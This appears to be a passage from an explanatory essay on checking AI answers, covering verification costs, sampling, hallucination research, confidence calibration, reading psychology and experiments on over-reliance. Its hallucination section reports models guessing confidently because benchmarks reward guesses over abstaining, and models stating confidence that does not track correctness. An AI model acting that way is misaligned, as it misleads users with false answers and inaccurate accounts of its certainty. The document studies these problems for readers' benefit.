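Suppose Ruth checks her claim with a second model that is wrong on half the questions the first gets wrong. If the two models give the same answer 60 to 87 per cent of the time when both are wrong, about 30 to 44 per cent of false claims would pass the check. A pass would raise the probability that her claim is true to between 0.95 and 0.97, but would still leave three or four times as much risk of error as her check of the ministry's page.

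Opening the link in the answer is usually better still, because it gives Ruth a source outside the model. But the system chose the page, which may be an outdated travel blog. She can avoid relying on that choice by starting from her question and finding the primary source herself. This is the original document or data that a claim rests on, here the ministry's own rule. The table ranks the four checks. Its pass rates are illustrative, and every row assumes that 95 per cent of true claims pass.

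| Check | How it can repeat the error | False claims that pass | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the same model again | The model has learned the wrong rule | 80% | 0.91 |
| Asking a different model | Both models learned from similar text | 30–44% | 0.95–0.97 |
| Opening the link in the answer | The system picked an unsuitable page | 20% | 0.98 |
| Finding the primary source unaided | The page is out of date, or Ruth misreads it | 10% | 0.99 |

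The order can change. If the link goes to the right page on the ministry's site, opening it is almost as good as finding it yourself, and much quicker. A different model with web search may also find a source that the first one missed. Some claims have no source to look up. Liu, Li and colleagues give the example of an engineer whose AI assistant recommends a software design. She can look up its factual claims in the documentation, but the judgement behind the recommendation may not be written down anywhere. To check that judgement, she would have to test the design or ask another engineer.

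### Checking a sample

Someone who uses AI for hundreds of similar claims can estimate p by checking some of them. Suppose a travel company checks 60 randomly chosen visa answers and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be about 5 per cent, because at that rate the chance of 60 correct answers in a row is roughly 4.6 per cent (0.95⁶⁰). The company can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 5 per cent. When no errors are found, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of checks. One error among the 60 would raise the limit to nearly 8 per cent.

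The company can then compare the sample's result with the threshold from the cost rule. The $30 visa check is worth its cost only if the error rate is above 1.9 per cent, so the company would need about 160 clean checks before it could safely drop the visa check. In Lijo's example, where the threshold is 0.85 per cent, it takes 352 clean drafts. These figures are also correct only if the auditors catch every error. If they catch only 80 per cent, 60 clean checks rule out error rates above about 6 per cent instead of 5.

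A sample with no errors is evidence only about claims of the same kind. Sixty correct answers about tourist visas for large countries are weak evidence about work permits or small countries, and no evidence about passports. The result can also become outdated when the developer updates the model or the governments change their rules. A low average error rate doesn't make any single claim safe to use when an error in it would be disastrous. The company might check one routine answer in twenty and still look up every rule for a customer who could face arrest.

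### Verification debt and decision gates

An unchecked claim can become more dangerous even if it is no less likely to be true. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) describes how this happens in research. A scientist asks an AI system a tentative question and within a dozen prompts has a literature review, proposed mechanisms, experiments and code. Checking them may mean reading the papers or running an experiment, and a single sentence can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate. The scientist may also lack the expertise to judge some of the material. More capable models can help with the checking, but they also produce more to check and lead people into fields they know less well.

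Mathematics is an extreme case. In October 2026, a month after publishing its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated manuscripts on 372 families of problems. The manuscripts were at different stages of verification, and some later had to be revised or withdrawn. Computer proof checkers can do much of the checking, but Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they meant to solve.

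For Celik and Al-Hashimi, verification debt begins only when a later claim or decision depends on the unchecked one, as with Ruth's 60-day itinerary. A researcher can keep a speculative mechanism in her notes for months if she labels it as speculation. Once she designs an experiment around it, the experiment depends on an unchecked claim. Each further step makes an error more damaging and the claim harder to trace to its origin. She may also come to believe the mechanism simply because she has worked with it for so long.

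One proposal is to set decision gates, where work stops until somebody has examined the claims that the next stage depends on. An accountable person must then either have any outstanding checks done or explicitly accept going ahead without them. Between gates, people can explore freely. To show what each gate depends on, the team would keep a map of its questions, claims, sources, assumptions and tests, recording where each came from and who checked it. If a test later refutes an assumption, the team would review everything that rests on it. The team could also use the map to find circular support, as when several AI agents agree because they drew on the same paper or on one another's output.

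Celik and Al-Hashimi do not want people to check everything, which would bring research to a halt. Many ideas lead nowhere, and checking those is mostly wasted effort. The cost rule helps explain why a gate is a good time to check. Suppose Ruth's visa claim has a 0.5 per cent chance of being wrong. A $30 check is then worth only $8 for her $2,000 trip. If she is booking the same trip for ten people, L rises to $20,000 and the check is worth $80. She should check just before she books, when she knows the claim matters and can still change the plan cheaply.

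Nobody has yet shown that gates and maps improve research. Celik and Al-Hashimi present their scheme as a proposal to test, and warn that a polished map could make a weak argument look authoritative and that a ticked box could hide a careless check. Keeping the map up to date also takes time, and for a holiday plan, a note beside the unconfirmed visa rule would be enough.

### Does checking cancel the time AI saves?

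In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), the legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues that, for lawyers, any gain in efficiency from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so the net value is often negligible. He presents this as a hypothesis, and a practitioner's reply, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that he offers no robust new evidence for it. The reply adds that firms adopt AI to save time on parts of a case, so AI can be useful even if it fails at legal research.

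Some reported time savings come from not checking. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, accepts it and finishes in six, leaving both errors for someone else. Dell'Acqua and colleagues saw something similar in an experiment on a task they chose because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants who had GPT-4 and some guidance on prompting took 26 minutes instead of 38, but only 60 per cent of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5 per cent of those without AI. Lijo calculates that the AI was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix.

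*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, measured how long it takes to review an AI's work. Experts reported that the tasks took them 404 minutes on average, and graders took 109 minutes to assess an AI's version. GPT-5 produced its version about 90 times faster than the experts, but its work was worse than a professional's 61 per cent of the time. If an expert reviews every version and redoes the task in those cases, the whole process is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. With GPT-4o, which succeeded less often, the process was slower than working without AI.

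These figures probably understate what current models save. The calculation assumes that the expert starts over after every failed draft, although many of GPT-5's losing versions were usable. By the same formula, the process would be about twice as fast if 80 per cent of drafts passed review. But while each review took 109 minutes, even a perfect, instant model could make the process at most 3.7 times faster.

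Checking is much quicker when the answer is somewhere on a page and the reader only has to confirm it. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of collecting data from 63 medical studies. In one, people did all the work. In the other, a version of Claude extracted the data and a person checked them. The second method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, including checking time, and was slightly more accurate, at 91 per cent against 89. The researchers had trouble tracking time consistently, but a small trial in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* also found that people worked faster with AI. Two medical researchers averaged 83 seconds per item when they checked an AI's suggestion and 114 seconds when they worked alone, and they were more accurate with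 the AI.

Software can further reduce the work of checking. *AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (2025) describes a tool that checked 916 references against several academic databases in 90 minutes. Its developers say this would take months by hand. Such a tool can catch invented references and retracted papers, leaving people more time to read the sources that matter most. Yuvaraj's argument is more convincing where the only reliable check is to do the work again, as when a lawyer must be sure that an AI's search hasn't missed an important case.

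## Why do false answers read like true ones?

Nobody can check everything, so people tend to save time by checking only the answers that look wrong. This misses false answers that look true, such as Ruth's "three months", which looked just as good as the correct "six months". False answers can look true partly because of how developers train and score language models, and partly because of how people read.

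### Why a model guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, developers fit the model to a huge body of text in which nothing labels a statement as true or false. This works well for spelling, which follows patterns, but no pattern connects people's names with their birthdays. To show what follows, the researchers compare generating true statements with the easier task of sorting true statements from false ones. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half random errors, and sort each one by whether the model gives it a probability above a certain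 threshold. For a freshly pretrained model,

share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of the pile sorted wrongly − small corrections

If nothing distinguishes true birthdays from false ones, a model sorting them can do no better than tossing a coin, so it is wrong half the time. The share of a model's generated answers that are false is at least twice its error rate at sorting, minus two corrections, so nearly every birthday it generates is false when those corrections are small. The first is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with the 364 wrong dates for every birthday. The second is small when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, as they usually do after pretraining.

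Models are most likely to get rarely mentioned facts wrong. Einstein's birthday appears in many places, but another person's may appear only once, in an obituary. Kalai and his co-authors use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The chance that the next observation will be something new is roughly the share of observations in the sample that occur exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about a fifth of later questions will concern people whose birthdays the text never gave, and a freshly pretrained model should get at least that many wrong. Mistakes in the training text would push the error rate higher.

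A model could avoid all these errors by declining to answer. Developers could teach this in the second stage, when they train the model to be useful, but they judge their progress by tests that mostly give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing raises the average score however small p is. Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for declining and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

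OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of this work for general readers, compares two models on short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first. If each right answer added a point and each wrong answer subtracted one, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4.

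Kalai and his co-authors want tests to state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess then has a positive expected score only if p is greater than t:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0 exactly when p > t

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine and a refusal scores zero, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 90 per cent. Artificial Analysis already deducts points for wrong answers in its factual test. The researchers' argument is about incentives, and they don't show how many false answers better scoring would prevent. Where wrong answers aren't penalised, web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than a refusal when the search finds nothing useful.

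Strong associations in a model's training text may also cause false answers, even to questions about famous people. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and ask whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. A model may choose Einstein because its training text connects him with relativity so often that the "not" has little effect. The researchers tested models from four developers on 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists, with web search off. In the hardest format, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37 per cent, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. For many of the errors, the same model gave the relevant facts correctly when asked for them separately.

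### What stated confidence is worth

Guesses would do less harm if each came with a good estimate of how likely it was to be right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models from 2025 and earlier for such estimates. The estimates averaged 88 per cent, but only 79 per cent of the answers were right. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are. In one task, they guessed the age at which somebody would die and estimated the chance that the guess was close. When "close" meant within a year, their average estimate was 34 per cent, but just under 10 per cent of the guesses were that close. Over the whole task, though, the estimates from models built for step-by-step reasoning averaged 53.5 per cent, very near their average score of 54.2.

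An AI's confidence can be accurate on average and still not help a reader judge a single answer. If it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is right on average but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A reader needs wrong answers to come with lower confidence than right ones. To measure this, researchers pick pairs of one right and one wrong answer at random and count how often the right one has the higher confidence, which would happen 50 per cent of the time by chance.

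In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) of Google DeepMind found that models' stated confidence scored only 51 to 68 per cent at predicting whether their multiple-choice answers were right, depending on the model, the questions and the rating scale. The probabilities the models computed for the answer options scored 62 to 80 per cent, but chatbot users rarely see these. Kumaran then showed each model its own answer and had it choose between giving that answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right. He concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer. The pattern also held in four reasoning models.

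Other work from 2026 mostly agrees. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between models' confidence in right and wrong answers. It also found that models were more confident in an answer when it was their own than when a user had proposed it. On the one narrow task tested in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the confidence figures from five of six leading models either gave no useful information about correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed a lot between models, so a figure mainly reflected which model gave it. These differences can mislead. In a chart-reading quiz in Sánchez's *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro got 84 per cent of the questions right with an average confidence of 98, while Claude Fable 5 got 97 per cent right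 with an average confidence of 89.

Hedging in ordinary prose is a weak sign that an answer is wrong. In an experiment by Sadi and colleagues, 64 per cent of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40 per cent of unhedged ones. It makes sense to check hedged answers first, but most of the wrong answers in that experiment were not hedged. Hedging scored 56 per cent on the measure Kumaran used.

### How readers notice that something is false

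People do some checking without trying. In plausibility monitoring, they quickly and routinely compare what they read with what they already know, so they immediately notice that something is wrong with a sentence like "Paris is the capital of Spain." Psychologists have disagreed about whether such a process exists.

In 1991 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert revived the philosopher Spinoza's idea that understanding a statement means accepting it at first. On this view, rejecting the statement is a second step that takes effort, so a tired or distracted reader may never reach it. Descartes, by contrast, thought that people can understand a statement and suspend judgement until they have examined it. In one of Gilbert's experiments, people learned invented facts and saw after each one whether it was true or false. In some trials, they also had to press a key when they heard a tone. They later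 tended to remember false statements from those trials as true, but not true ones as false. In another experiment, people read crime reports in which the colour of the ink marked some statements as false. Readers who were hurried or distracted often took these statements as true and let them influence the prison terms they recommended.

Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, point out that Gilbert's participants had no knowledge to check the statements against. Some of the statements were invented facts about an imaginary animal called a glark. In ordinary reading, people use their own knowledge to build a mental picture of the situation a text describes. A statement that contradicts this knowledge doesn't fit the picture, so readers should notice it quickly.

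Their four experiments supported this. In the first two, people who had relevant knowledge rejected false statements efficiently, even while doing a second task. The other two adapted a test by John Ridley Stroop, who showed in 1935 that people are slow to name the colour of a word's ink when the word names a different colour, because they cannot help reading it. In the new version, people read a sentence one word at a time and judged whether a word was spelled correctly. "Edible" is spelled correctly in "Soft soap is edible", but people took longer to say so than they did after a true sentence, because they knew that soap isn't edible. This interference is called the epistemic Stroop effect. The fourth experiment also found that true statements slowed down negative responses.

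In *Can readers ignore implausibility?* (2013), Isberner and Richter tested whether the effect extends from plain facts to everyday events. Seventy students read pairs of sentences such as "Frank has a broken pipe. He calls the plumber." In the implausible version, Frank has a broken leg. The students again judged only the spelling of the last word, and took 1,035 milliseconds on average when it was implausible and 962 when it was plausible. To check whether the delay arose because implausible words are harder to predict, the researchers also used plausible words that few people would expect, such as "tradesman". Predictability did not explain the result. In a second experiment, participants judged whether the word had changed colour instead of how it was spelled, and implausible words still interfered with "yes" responses.

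Gilbert's results and Richter's are compatible if readers quickly reject falsehoods when they know something relevant and tend to accept them when they don't. Glarks are quite a good model of asking an AI system about something unfamiliar, though they are a strange subject for a study of ordinary reading. Ruth asked how long her passport had to be valid because she had no idea. Neither three months nor six conflicted with anything she knew, and she was busy planning a holiday.

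Readers are least able to notice an implausible claim on the subjects where they most need an AI system. Models are also most likely to get facts wrong when few texts mention them, and few readers know those facts. A wrong answer still tends to have the right form, because a language model generates likely text. For example, it may give the wrong date for a birthday, or a round but incorrect number of months for a passport rule.

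### Missing errors one could have caught

People can miss an error even when they know the fact that contradicts it. In 1981, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", though they knew that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this failure to use what one knows to spot an error "knowledge neglect". People overlook the wrong name because Moses, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure, and because they are concentrating on the number.

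*Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information* (Wertgen and Richter, 2020) describes related findings. People who read a story containing a claim like "the Atlantic is the largest ocean" sometimes repeat it in a later quiz, even though they know the Pacific is larger. In another experiment, by Williams and colleagues, errors of the Moses kind disrupted people's reading even when they noticed nothing wrong. Readers seem to compare what they read with what they remember, but they aren't always aware of the result.

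Ease of reading can also lead people to overlook what they know. Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repeating a false statement made it seem truer even to people who knew the right answer, probably because familiar statements are easier to process. For the same reason, an expert reading a smooth summary of her own field could miss a swapped name. She is still better placed to catch the error than a beginner, who doesn't know the right name.

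### The cues people use to judge a speaker

People also judge who is talking. Dan Sperber and colleagues (2010) call the mental processes people use to look for reasons to doubt what others communicate "epistemic vigilance". These processes work alongside comprehension and draw on the speaker's competence, motives and track record, on signs such as hesitation, and on whether the message is consistent. In Wertgen and Richter's own experiments, readers combined such cues with what they already knew. They found a plainly false statement less plausible, and it slowed their reading more, when the story attributed it to an expert rather than a non-expert.

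Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, proposes that chatbots get past this vigilance without any deception. A person who talks fluently about passport rules has probably dealt with them, because fluency on a technical subject is hard to fake. But a language model writes fluently about everything. It also helps without sacrificing anything, and it has no obvious reason to mislead. Maynard calls these features "honest non-signals" because they are real but don't indicate what they would in a person. A friend who was unsure might have paused and told Ruth "three months, I think", and that pause would have given her a reason to look it up.

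People have learned to discount an advertiser's claim that a product is the best, because anyone can say so and the advertiser wants their money. Maynard thinks that readers don't discount AI text in the same way. It takes almost no effort to produce but looks as if it took a lot, and it responds to the reader's own question.

The hypothesis is plausible but untested. Maynard cites experiments in which AI-written messages changed people's attitudes, but acknowledges that they measured short-term persuasion, not a failure of vigilance. He suggests testing whether hesitations in AI text make people believe it less. He also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable because they use AI more and trust themselves to notice its mistakes, though the same experience might make them better judges. People learn much of their vigilance, as they did with advertising, so they may also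 learn to discount fluent AI text.

### Five ways to judge a source

Magnus, who has doubts about chatbot testimony, examines five methods people use to decide whether to believe a claim online. He first listed them in 2009, when the worry was Wikipedia. His account of chatbots dates from 2023 and early 2024, so some of his conclusions need revising.

The first method is to rely on the authority of the source. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be an authority because it contains only a model of how people write, with no independent connection to the world. He compares it to a chess program trained on conversations about chess, which would sometimes make illegal moves or tell an anecdote about Bobby Fischer instead of moving. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argue that nothing inside a model separates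 true continuations from false ones. That is too strong, since the answer probabilities in Kumaran's experiments did separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent. They also say that adding search makes a system "more convincing rather than more knowing". But a system that links to a ministry's website gives the reader an authority to consult, which the ChatGPT of early 2023 could not do. The reader has to open the page to benefit from the ministry's authority.

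People also judge what they read by whether the style is plausible. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because people usually pick up the language of a subject while learning its content. Magnus says that chatbots break this connection and that better models have made the problem worse. Length also misleads people. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal probabilities, people's confidence came closer to the model's actual accuracy.

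Readers can recognize some false answers because their content is implausible, according to Magnus. He asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an obscure idea in the philosophy of science, and it replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. The names don't match, so even a reader who has never heard of the thesis can see the mistake. But he argues that plausibility is no reason to trust an answer, because a chatbot doesn't distinguish a guess from an assertion. This has changed somewhat. A model that declines half the hard questions, as GPT-5-thinking-mini did, gives a reader more reason to believe the answers it does provide. Checking for implausible content has probably become less useful, because absurd mistakes are rarer and the remaining errors are harder to see.

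Magnus's fourth method, which he calls calibration, is to ask about something one already knows and trust the source more if it answers correctly. This is reasonable with a person, whose knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where one's own does. ChatGPT gave Magnus good answers about inductive risk, a well-known topic, and then false ones about the obscure thesis related to it. The model he used is long out of date, but the problem remains. The facts readers can test are mostly common ones, which models usually get right, but readers need help with the rarer ones. Hu and colleagues also found that a model can pass a test on each separate fact and still combine them wrongly.

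The last method is sampling, which means believing only what several sources agree on. Magnus says that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and later measurements of shared errors mostly support him. Consulting a range of traditional sources works better, but he wonders why anyone who does that would also consult a chatbot. That was a fair question in 2023, but a system with web search can now find the ministry's page, the embassy's page and an airline's entry rules in a few seconds, and Ruth can compare them herself.

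## How often do people accept wrong AI answers?

False AI answers are hard to recognise, but we can't infer from this how often they mislead people. Someone who gives a wrong answer after reading a wrong reply may have followed it or may already have believed the same thing. Researchers therefore need to know what that person would have said without the AI.

### Two measures of reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had people answer each question twice, before and after seeing an AI's advice. The researchers look at cases where the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right, and calculate two shares:

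relative AI reliance = own errors corrected after right advice ÷ all own errors that met right advice

relative self-reliance = own right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all own right answers that met wrong advice

Perfect reliance would score 1 on both measures. They leave out cases where the AI agrees with the person's first answer, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

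Suppose Ruth and her brother each answer ten yes-or-no questions about entry rules, and each gets five right. The AI system disagrees with them every time, so it is right on the five they got wrong and wrong on the other five. Ruth accepts four of the AI's five correct answers, so her relative AI reliance is 0.8. She also accepts three of its five wrong answers and rejects only two, so her relative self-reliance is 0.4. Her brother accepts only one answer, which is correct, so he scores 0.2 and 1. Both finish with six right answers out of ten, although Ruth needs to be more sceptical of the AI and her brother less.

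The rate at which people follow an AI's advice may not show how often they accept its wrong answers. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and whose users follow it two-thirds of the time. The users are always right if they reject only its wrong recommendations, but right only a third of the time if they reject only correct ones.

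In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was right half the time. In the group that saw only the advice, accuracy barely changed, from 55.5 per cent before to 53.9 per cent after. But these participants corrected only 30 per cent of their errors when the advice was right, and gave up 28 per cent of their right answers when it was wrong.

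Following wrong advice doesn't always make people less accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 hard questions, 76 of which the AI got wrong. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its answers adopted them more often than not. Yet their accuracy on those 76 questions was not significantly different from the accuracy of people working alone, so many of them would probably have been wrong without the AI.

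### Puzzles with a faulty assistant

The best-known recent experiments are in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They ran three experiments, with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials in all, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the most famous puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

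Participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access opened it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

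The table gives the percentage of puzzles that people solved in the first and third experiments. The figures for people with a chatbot include the puzzles on which they never opened it.

| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third, with reward and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

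In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 14, from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent, when it was wrong. Participants gave only one answer to each puzzle, so the two reliance measures cannot be calculated exactly. But the fall means that wrong advice made people miss roughly 31 per cent of the answers they would otherwise have got right, close to the 28 per cent in the hotel experiment. The 31 per cent figure is far below 80 per cent because people often ignored the chatbot, and because many who followed it would have given the tempting wrong answer without help.

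Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 per cent, even though about half its answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny. They infer it from people's answers, without observing how those people thought, so someone who considered the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it persuasive would also count as having surrendered.

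The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 47 to 33 per cent. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, hurried participants solved 71 per cent of the puzzles when it was right and 12 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 80 and 20 per cent for those with unlimited time. Hurried people followed wrong answers about as often as the others did, but were less likely to work out the right answer themselves. Across all three experiments, people who opened the chatbot when it was wrong rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 20 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent under time pressure.

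In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent among the other participants, and followed slightly more of its right ones. So they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. But they still solved fewer puzzles when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. Because the same participants received both the rewards and the feedback, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

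People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. An increase of one standard deviation in trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer, rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle, by about 4.4. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, were more likely to reject a wrong answer and solve the puzzle.

### Giving up "I don't know"

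In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured whether people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, because these details rarely appear in text. The model that supplied the advice, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always answered these questions wrongly. Participants could always leave the answer blank or write that they didn't know.

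In the first experiment, people without AI suspended judgement on 36 per cent of the questions, compared with 6 per cent for people who could ask the AI. In a repeat that used recorded AI answers, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. In the other three experiments, some participants also gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they suspended judgement. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do above search results.

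| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, advice on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, advice on request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, reminders of the stakes | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, reminders of the stakes | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, automatic advice | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
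| 4, automatic advice | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without money at stake, people with AI gave about a third as many right answers as people without it. The AI therefore led them to get questions wrong that they would have got right on their own. In the second experiment, people with AI rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for people without it.

Financial incentives helped a little. People asked for advice less often and gave more right answers when they had advice, and in the last two experiments they also declined to answer somewhat more often. But under these rules, answering pays only if a person is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. Based on the second experiment's figures, people with AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with about 1 cent for people without it.

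Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer may lower the threshold at which people think they know enough to respond. A simpler explanation is that participants expected the AI to be right. A film encyclopaedia would probably also make people say "I don't know" much less often, and few people would find that worrying. The experiments didn't compare AI advice with advice from a person or a reference work, so they can't show how much of the effect is specific to AI.

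The questions are also easier for better models. In July 2026 the researchers tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on them, and the models were often right. All three got the hardest question wrong, which was what vehicle a character called Monica drives in an Italian comedy. One answer was a scooter, another was that she has no car of her own, and the third was the wrong model of Toyota. The answers differed, so anyone who had asked two of the models would have seen that something was wrong.

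### Is it unreasonable to follow the AI?

Following a source that is usually right is sensible, even though it sometimes leads to a wrong answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a person who is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI on the one occasion when it is wrong, a measure based on outcomes counts this as a mistake. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the strategy, and call reliance appropriate if the person follows the AI when it can be expected to do better than they would. Schemmer and colleagues similarly accept that if an AI's errors follow no pattern that people could detect, the best policy is always to follow either the AI or one's own judgement, whichever is more accurate on average.

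A serious objection to reading the experiments as evidence of foolishness is that participants had no warning of how often the AI would be wrong. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and the film advice was almost always wrong. Someone whose experience of chatbots had been good could reasonably have expected better. Shaw and Nave themselves say that deferring to a statistically superior system may be optimal.

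Their own figures show how much depends on the chatbot's error rate. If people had behaved exactly as they did in the first experiment, but the chatbot had been right 95 per cent of the time, they would have solved about 69 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 46 per cent without it. Of the 31 per cent they failed to solve, the chatbot would have had the right answer for 28 percentage points, so failing to ask the chatbot or follow it would have been a much bigger problem than over-reliance. By the same arithmetic, access to the chatbot improves accuracy on average if it is right more than about 36 per cent of the time.

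The objection is weaker where checking is easy. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, which anybody can work out in a few seconds. In the first experiment, participants lost nothing by making a mistake, so they had little reason to check. In the third, they had money at stake and feedback showed them that the chatbot made mistakes, yet they still followed 58 per cent of its wrong answers. That figure may exaggerate their carelessness, because seven puzzles gave them little time to learn from the feedback.

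People who know the subject and answer first can be much harder to mislead. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in tournaments with AI teammates. Each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, then gave a final answer. The teams gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion only 1.7 per cent of the time, and missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to benefit from a right one. But when one of the AI systems agreed with a team's wrong first answer, teams missed 64.5 per cent of those opportunities. So experts can also rely on AI too much, by taking its agreement as confirmation.

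### Do people miss rare errors more often?

Because real systems are wrong less often than the ones in these experiments, people may be less alert to their errors. Automation researchers use the term complacency for when an operator monitors a system too little and so misses its failures. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems and affects experts as well as beginners. In one experiment the paper describes, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

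Checking a reliable system less can be sensible. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models in which people look at information according to its expected value and the effort needed to get it. The cost rule for checking uses much the same reasoning. Suppose an AI improves from 10 per cent wrong answers to 1 per cent, and its users go from missing half of the errors to missing nine in ten. Undetected errors still fall from 5 per cent of all answers to 0.9 per cent, so the users are much better off on average even though they accept a larger share of the wrong answers they see.

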